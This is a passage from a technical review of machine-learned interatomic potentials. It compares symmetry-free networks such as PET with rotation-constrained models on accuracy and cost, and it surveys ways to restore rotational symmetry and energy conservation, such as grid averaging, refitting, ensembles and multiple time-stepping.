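| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 9.0 |

Like Kreiman and colleagues' transformer, TransIP beats the small eSEN models on energy but not on forces. The medium eSEN and GemNet-OC beat it on both. On the same chip, the largest TransIP processes about 25,000 atoms per second and the small eSEN about 15,000. Elhag and colleagues don't match training computation across the models or report the speed of the two stronger ones, so we can't tell from their results which design gives the lowest error for a given amount of computation.

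### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies report errors. Brehmer and colleagues give squared errors, in which the free network is worse by a factor of about two. Kreiman and colleagues give plain errors, in which the free network's forces are worse by a factor of 1.41, and the square of 1.41 is 2. With training operations held equal, the two studies therefore find a similar handicap for forces, even though one concerns falling objects and the other molecules. The energies show the opposite result, and Brehmer and colleagues' task has no counterpart to them. (The comparison is rough, because one study averages squared errors and the other absolute ones.)

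The free networks also differ in how much they have to learn. PET has locality and translation symmetry built in, whereas Kreiman and colleagues' transformer starts with neither. PET's success therefore shows only that a network can do without built-in rotation symmetry when other physics is still built in.

The task in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment may have favoured the constrained transformer. They point out that its multiplication rules can express free flight and gravity with very few numbers. This would explain why tiny versions of it did well, but the advantage would come from that particular design rather than from rotation symmetry in general.

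Tuning is harder to equalise than data or computation because researchers know their own architecture best. Brehmer and colleagues designed the constrained transformer that won their comparison, and PET also won comparisons run by its own designers. On leaderboards, each group trains its own model in its own way.

None of these studies repeats Brehmer and colleagues' sweep with atoms, which would be a more decisive experiment. It would train networks like PET and eSEN on the same structures, at many network sizes and for many lengths of time, and plot the error against both training operations and training hours.

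### When a constraint leaves out part of the answer

A constrained network can also lose accuracy because its designers simplified it. Lysogorskiy and colleagues explain that an expansion in symmetric patterns can represent any interaction within its range if it has enough terms. But the computation grows so steeply with angular order that designers truncate the expansion. According to Abbott and colleagues, networks in the literature rarely use internal features above order 4. To predict a quantity of higher order, they multiply lower-order features together.

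Such products can miss part of the answer. Suppose an atom has two identical neighbours at equal distances, like the oxygen in water. Symmetry singles out only one direction, the bisector of the two bonds. Multiplying this direction by itself gives an order-2 pattern that is the same all the way round the bisector, so it can't distinguish the plane of the molecule from the perpendicular plane. A full description of the atom's surroundings contains a second order-2 pattern that can.

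In more symmetric surroundings, whole orders vanish. For example, an atom at the centre of a regular octahedron has six neighbours, one in each direction along the x, y and z axes. The arrows to these neighbours add up to zero, so order 1 vanishes. The order-2 pattern 3z² − 1 equals 2 for the two neighbours on the z axis and −1 for the other four, so it also adds up to zero. Orders 3 and 5 vanish too. The first pattern to survive has order 4, and multiplying the vanished orders together cannot produce it because they are all zero.

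Gold atoms in a crystal have surroundings with this symmetry. Abbott and colleagues tested MACE and PET in the same way, training each network on one gold structure and then having it predict a target with orders 0 to 6 for 99 others. Because the atoms are slightly displaced, the low-order features are small but not zero. A truncated network can therefore fit the training structure by multiplying these features by huge, finely balanced factors, but the same factors give wrong predictions for other structures.

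| Order of the target | Training structure | 99 other structures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the highest order MACE uses for the neighbours | fits | accurate |
| Higher, but reachable by multiplication | fits | often no better than predicting zero |
| Beyond the reach of multiplication | fails | fails |

The truncation causes the failure, not a shortage of weights. A MACE network that used all orders up to 6 still generalised when Abbott and colleagues cut it from 2.1 million weights to 0.34 million, with errors of 2.5% to 9.1% for the orders above zero. PET has no angular order to truncate, and nearly all its versions generalised at every order.

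Avoiding truncation makes a constrained network slower to run. Even with the specialised routines, the untruncated MACE networks took 7.4 to 12.6 microseconds per atom, compared with 4.3 to 6.2 for PET. But PET took 10 to 11 hours to train, while MACE took less than one. PET trained on 6.4 million rotated copies of a single structure, and its error was still falling when training stopped.

The result matters most for quantities of high angular order. Energies and forces have orders 0 and 1, which even a heavily truncated network represents directly. Message passing can also supply missing patterns from neighbouring atoms whose surroundings are less symmetric, though Abbott and colleagues note that this doesn't always work in crystals.

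### Accuracy outside the training data

None of these studies compares free and constrained models on unfamiliar chemistry with equal data, training computation and tuning. The OMol25 errors in this section are all for unseen compositions, and the constrained models have lower force errors. But the tables don't include the same models' errors on familiar compositions, so they don't show which kind of model loses more accuracy when the chemistry changes.

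Electron densities allow a closer comparison. Abbott and colleagues tested PET against NequIP, a constrained network that other researchers had trained on the same molecules. When both networks had learned the same description of the density, PET came close to NequIP's accuracy on familiar molecules, but NequIP was more accurate on the out-of-distribution test set, which contains larger molecules than the training set. PET's training settings were not tuned for a network of its size, so these results may understate how accurate it can be.

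Abbott and colleagues then gave PET a better target, with coefficients that minimise the electrostatic energy of the error in the density instead of the squared error. This change alone made the reference data seven to nine times as accurate for the total energy. PET trained on the new target beat NequIP on every measure in both test sets, although its lead was marginal in one test on the larger molecules. It also ran in about a third of the time per atom. Nobody has trained NequIP on the new target, so the result doesn't show that the free architecture is better.

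Bigi and colleagues compare several potentials that were all trained on the same crystals, the MPtrj collection, and then tested on surfaces and molecules. All reference values come from one consistent set of DFT calculations. Each cell gives the energy error in meV per atom, followed by the force error in meV/Å.

| Test structures | PET (free) | SevenNet | MACE-MP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals from MPtrj | 5.5 / 9.1 | 9.8 / 25.5 | 15.1 / 50.8 |
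| Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 42.4 / 117 | 45.7 / 163 | 82.4 / 170 |
| Small molecules (SPICE) | 13.0 / 82 | 11.3 / 139 | 10.6 / 167 |
| Larger molecules (MD22) | 7.4 / 101 | 11.1 / 146 | 9.4 / 183 |

PET has the lowest force errors on every test set, but its lead is smaller on unfamiliar structures. SevenNet's force error is 2.8 times PET's on the crystals and only 1.4 to 1.7 times PET's on the other sets. On the small molecules, both constrained models predict energies better than PET. Part of PET's large lead on the crystals may come from fitting its training set more closely, since the test crystals overlap with that set. The models also differ in age, size and length of training.

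Another test by Bigi and colleagues shows that a free model can fail badly on chemistry absent from its training data. They compared a preliminary version of their large PET model with the constrained model GRACE. Both were trained on the same three collections of crystals, which included no surfaces or molecules. PET predicted the energies of distorted organic molecules better, with an average error of 7.2 kcal/mol against GRACE's 12.1. But for the energies of reactions on catalyst surfaces, PET's average error was 4.21 eV and GRACE's was 0.70 eV. Bigi and colleagues suspect that a few extreme errors dominate PET's average, and they treat these results as qualitative because the tests' DFT settings differ from those of the training data.

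The missing constraint can't fully explain the surface errors. A PET model trained only on MPtrj had an error of 1.26 eV on the same reactions, close to a SevenNet model's 1.28 eV. A PET model fine-tuned on a collection that includes surfaces and molecules had an error of 0.33 eV.

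## Restoring a law during or after training

Someone who chooses a free model can still repair its symmetry errors. Some repairs work on a finished model and barely increase its running time, while others multiply the running time or require new training.

### A new random rotation at every step

In molecular dynamics, the program can rotate the structure randomly before each force calculation, invert it half the time, and then reverse these operations on the forces. The orientation error then changes from step to step, so it can't keep pushing the atoms in one direction. Bigi and colleagues (2026) recommend this method, citing the water study by Langer and colleagues, and describe the extra computation as negligible.

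The drawback is that the forces no longer come from a single energy function, so the energy of an isolated system drifts even when every prediction is a gradient. The drift is slow because the errors are effectively random and mostly cancel. If each force component has a random error of size σ, a step of length Δt adds σ²Δt²/2m of kinetic energy on average, where m is the atom's mass. With one-femtosecond steps and σ = 1 meV/Å, close to the orientation error Langer and colleagues found in liquid water, water would warm by roughly 40 K per nanosecond. PET's direct forces heated water about 180 times as fast.

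Even a weak thermostat can remove 40 K per nanosecond. But the random rotations cause problems in simulations that must conserve energy, and in relaxations that must reach very small forces, because the forces never settle below the size of the random error.

### Imposing a symmetry the user already knows

Someone who relaxes a crystal often knows its symmetry in advance. The program can then average the predicted forces and stress over the crystal's symmetry operations, which removes any part that would break the symmetry. This takes only one prediction per step, because each operation gives the same crystal with its atoms relabelled, and PET doesn't use the labels.

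Bigi and colleagues found in tests on titanium that this kept the crystal in its BCC form with both gradient and direct forces. The remaining stress was too small to create false unstable vibrations. For phonon calculations, they also recommend shifting each atom in both directions and taking the difference between the resulting forces. With a network that only approximately respects rotation, this can more than halve the error, because small inconsistencies between equivalent shifts average out.

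Neither measure makes the network more equivariant. It can still predict slightly different energies for two copies of a crystal in different orientations. A liquid also has no crystal symmetry to impose.

### Averaging over a grid of rotations

A more general fix is to average the predictions over many orientations of the input, which multiplies the running time by the number of orientations. Abbott and colleagues use grids of 416 or 760 rotations and inversions when they need an accurate average.

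Even much smaller grids can help. The 36 orientations that Langer and colleagues used for water cut the error at least tenfold, whereas 36 random ones would cut it only about sixfold, because averaging over random samples divides the error by the square root of their number. A well-chosen grid does better because it almost exactly cancels the parts of the error that vary slowly with orientation, which make up most of PET's orientation error.

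When forces are computed as the gradient of a predicted energy, averaging over a fixed grid of orientations also preserves energy conservation. The average of several energy functions is an energy function, and its gradient is the average of the forces after they are rotated back. The averaged energy still depends very slightly on orientation because the grid has a finite number of points. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's original PET paper describes an exact alternative that evaluates the network in coordinate systems attached to the atoms, but Bigi and colleagues did not use it for their 2026 models.

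How much averaging helps depends on how much of the total error comes from orientation. In the tests described earlier, averaging improved the large PET model's relaxed crystals but did little for the badly predicted spectra. When the model predicted forces directly, averaging also lowered its error in thermal conductivity from 0.216 to 0.197.

### Refitting the last layer

The weights of PET's linear last layer cancel most of the unwanted angular patterns. Domina and colleagues calculate better weights for a finished model while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They minimise

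L = L_μ + γ L_σ,

where L_μ is the squared error averaged over all orientations, L_σ is the squared equivariance error, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so the best weights follow from a system of linear equations, without gradient descent. The refitted model runs exactly as fast as before.

For direct stresses, this halved the equivariance error while raising the total error by less than 1%. PET learned this output late, so the original weights were not yet fully adjusted. Most other outputs improved only modestly, as expected, since L_μ already contains the squared equivariance error once, even when γ is zero. Ordinary training on rotated examples minimises an estimate of the same quantity, so a well-trained last layer can improve only slightly.

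Abbott and colleagues found the same for magnetic shieldings of hydrogen and carbon. Refitting lowered the equivariance error by 2% to 11% and changed the total error by less than 1%. They conclude that the remaining asymmetry has to be reduced in the hidden features. A last layer can remove an unwanted pattern and keep a correct one only if the features mix the two in different proportions.

The refit goes through the training data once, but makes a prediction for each structure in every orientation of a grid. Abbott and colleagues used a fine grid, which has 2,580 operations by their rule for building grids. With 50,114 training structures, that makes about 129 million predictions. Their largest model processed about 100 million structures during training, and training on a structure takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction for it. The refit therefore took around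 40% as much computation as training, though a coarser grid would reduce this.

### Separate heads for each symmetry channel

Before training, a designer can give each symmetry channel its own output head. Each head can then specialise, whereas a shared head has to produce one set of features that suits every channel. For the magnetic shieldings, using separate heads reduced the equivariance error more than refitting did. The table gives the error of Abbott and colleagues' largest model for carbon, in parts per million (ppm).

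| Part of the shielding | Shared head | Shared head, refitted | Separate heads | Separate heads, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.446 | 0.438 | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Pseudovector | 0.561 | 0.501 | 0.460 | 0.433 |
| ℓ = 2 | 0.610 | 0.564 | 0.530 | 0.509 |

Separate heads also lowered the total error for the pseudovector, from 3.58 to 2.70 ppm. They added about 5 million weights to a network of 67 million, so the extra running time is small. In the smallest shielding models, however, they left the equivariance error unchanged or made it slightly worse. They also made little difference for dipoles and polarizabilities, where the two designs differ by only one head.

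Even before refitting, the errors in the fourth column account for at most 3.3% of the squared total error, so removing them would improve accuracy by less than 2%. Reducing them further is worthwhile mainly for users who need consistent predictions across orientations. For a high-order target that the network doesn't learn at all, finer angular inputs are a better remedy.

### Why ensembles become more symmetric

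The mean prediction of an ensemble is also more symmetric than that of a single network. To see why, take one structure and turn each network's prediction back to the original orientation. Let d_k(g) be the difference between network k's prediction at orientation g and its own average over all orientations. The mean prediction of N networks then deviates by (d₁ + … + d_N)/N, and its squared equivariance error is

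A_N² = (1/N²) [Σₖ ⟨‖d_k‖²⟩ + Σ_{j≠k} ⟨d_j · d_k⟩],

where the angle brackets are averages over orientations. If the deviations of different networks are unrelated, the products in the second sum average to zero. The first sum is N times the squared error of a typical network, so A_N = A/√N.

The second sum vanishes only if the networks have no deviation in common. Independent training alone doesn't ensure this, because every network might deviate in the same direction. Under its assumptions, the theorem on augmented ensembles described earlier rules out a shared deviation by showing that the expected deviation is zero. Abbott and colleagues cite *Emergent equivariance in deep ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) for the finding that equivariance emerges as an ensemble grows.

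They tested ensembles of one, two, four and eight PET models on magnetic shieldings, and the equivariance error closely followed the predicted N^(−1/2) scaling for every symmetry channel and model size they tried. An ensemble of eight therefore has about 35% of the equivariance error of a single network. The total error falls less and soon levels off, partly because networks trained on the same data share some mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

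Training and running eight networks takes nearly eight times as much computation as one, so Abbott and colleagues also tried ensembles whose members share part of the network. When the members shared everything except their output heads, the ensemble had almost no advantage over a single model. When they shared only the first round of message passing, the ensemble regained part of its advantage.

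Shared layers give the members the same unwanted angular patterns, so their deviations are no longer unrelated. If c is the correlation between the deviations of any two members, the formula becomes

A_N² = A² [c + (1 − c)/N].

| Correlation c | Equivariance error of eight members, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 96% |

An ensemble's error can't fall below √c times that of a single network, however many members it has, where c is the correlation between the members' errors. Abbott and colleagues don't report the correlations, but a value near 1 would explain why averaging members that differ only in their heads reduces the error so little.

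For rotation alone, averaging one network over a grid is usually better, since it needs no extra training and can cancel the error faster than N^(−1/2). An ensemble also averages out other differences between the networks. Abbott and colleagues expect any improvement in the badly predicted spectra would have to come from this effect. Some applications may not need either method. In nuclear magnetic resonance crystallography, researchers compare the shieldings of all the carbon or hydrogen nuclei in a molecule together, which already averages out much of the orientation error. There, one large PET model matched or beat an earlier ensemble of eight.

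### Penalising forces that don't conserve energy

Rotating the input can't repair direct forces that fail to conserve energy. One alternative is to add the Jacobian asymmetry η to the training loss, but computing the full Jacobian takes 3N evaluations for N atoms, which is too many for routine training.

Random directions could make the penalty affordable. If the components of a vector **u** are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, then

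⟨‖(J − Jᵀ)**u**‖²⟩ = 4‖J_anti‖².

One random direction per training step therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared asymmetry and requires two derivative calculations instead of 3N for N atoms. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi and colleagues mention that such approximations would reduce the computation, but they don't test them. They also suggest having a network predict forces both directly and as energy gradients, and penalising the difference. Like the asymmetry penalty, this penalty needs no DFT labels.

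A penalty reduces the violation but doesn't eliminate it, and what remains may still be too large for a long simulation. In the spring example, the heating is proportional to the strength of the swirl. If the same holds for water, and a penalty made the non-conservative part of PET's direct forces ten times weaker, the liquid would still heat by 0.7 K per picosecond, or 700 K over a nanosecond.

### Training on direct forces first

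Direct forces are useful in training even if the finished model doesn't use them. Differentiating the energy makes each training step slower, so a designer can first train the network to predict energies and direct forces, then continue training with forces computed from the energy. The network learns most of the chemistry in the first stage, and the second stage makes the slope of its energy match the true forces.

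On the water data, one pass through the training set took 5.6 seconds with direct forces and 15.3 seconds with gradient forces. Bigi and colleagues found that the two-stage method took about a third of the time to reach the same accuracy as training with gradient forces throughout.

| PET on water | Energy error (meV per atom) | Gradient-force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient forces throughout | 0.55 | 19.4 |
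| Direct forces first, then gradient forces | 0.50 | 20.0 |

The method also saved time on a small sample of molecules on catalyst surfaces, and the 2026 PET model with 730 million weights uses it. If the user runs the finished model with gradient forces, it conserves energy exactly, so the method shortens training but does not speed up simulations. The second stage does not specifically address rotation.

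### Correcting direct forces every few steps

If the designer keeps training the direct output during the second stage, the finished model can produce both direct and gradient forces. A simulation can then use the fast direct forces for most steps and occasionally correct them with gradient forces. This is *multiple time-stepping*, an older technique for combining a force that is fast to compute with one that is slow.

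The program advances the atoms by M ordinary steps of length Δt using direct forces. Before and after each block of M steps, it also changes the momenta by

½MΔt (**f**_gradient − **f**_direct).

Over the block, the direct forces change the atoms' momenta by about MΔt **f**_direct. The two corrections together replace this change with MΔt **f**_gradient, so the atoms move, on average, as if the gradient forces had acted throughout. This works if the difference between the two forces changes little within a block, so the direct forces still have to be accurate.

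Suppose a gradient evaluation takes F times as long as a direct one and provides the direct forces as well. A block then takes M − 1 direct evaluations and one gradient evaluation, so the average time per step, relative to direct forces alone, is

(M − 1 + F)/M = 1 + (F − 1)/M.

For F = 2 and M = 8, this is 1.125, a slowdown of 12.5%. Bigi and colleagues' program computes the direct forces separately instead of reusing those from the gradient evaluation, so the relative run time rises to 1 + F/M, or 1.25 here. They measured F = 1.92 for water and timed simulations with three values of M.

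| M | Predicted time without reuse | Measured time, water | Measured time, oxygen on an alloy surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

With M = 8, the simulations were nearly 20% slower than with direct forces alone. They still took almost 40% less time than simulations that used gradient forces at every step.

The corrections removed the faults that thermostats couldn't. At constant energy, the water no longer heated up. With a strong global thermostat, the average temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were both within 0.1 K of the target, and the arrangement of the molecules matched the simulations with gradient forces. The method also works for stresses. A box of water at constant pressure settled at the correct size even though the program computed gradient stresses only every eighth step.

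With M = 16, the temperature drifted again, but for a different reason. The bond between oxygen and hydrogen vibrates with a period of about 9 femtoseconds, and widely spaced corrections can resonate with such a vibration and amplify it. Since M = 16 saves only about another 12% of the running time, Bigi and colleagues see little reason to go beyond M = 8.

### Choosing a repair for each use

The choice depends mainly on whether small errors can build up. In screening, they rarely change the answer. Using direct forces without averaging over orientations, the large PET model correctly classified 97.3% of crystals as stable or unstable, compared with 97.7% for the best setting. Small errors matter much more in phonon calculations and long simulations.

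| Use | Which forces | How to handle rotation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening many crystals | direct forces are usually enough | no repair at first; average over a grid for borderline crystals | errors in the learned energies |
| Relaxing a structure | gradient forces, especially if small distortions matter | impose the symmetry if known; otherwise average over a grid, and use a looser tolerance when classifying the result | an unstable structure can still slide away if its symmetry isn't imposed |
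| Phonons | gradient forces | impose the symmetry during relaxation; shift atoms both ways | a rough energy surface |
| Long constant-energy runs | gradient forces, or direct forces corrected every eight steps | keep one orientation or a fixed grid; random rotations only with a thermostat | a slight preference for some orientations |
| Dipoles, shieldings and other tensor properties | not needed | separate heads during training; then average over a grid, or use an ensemble if other errors matter too | poor predictions for rare chemistry |
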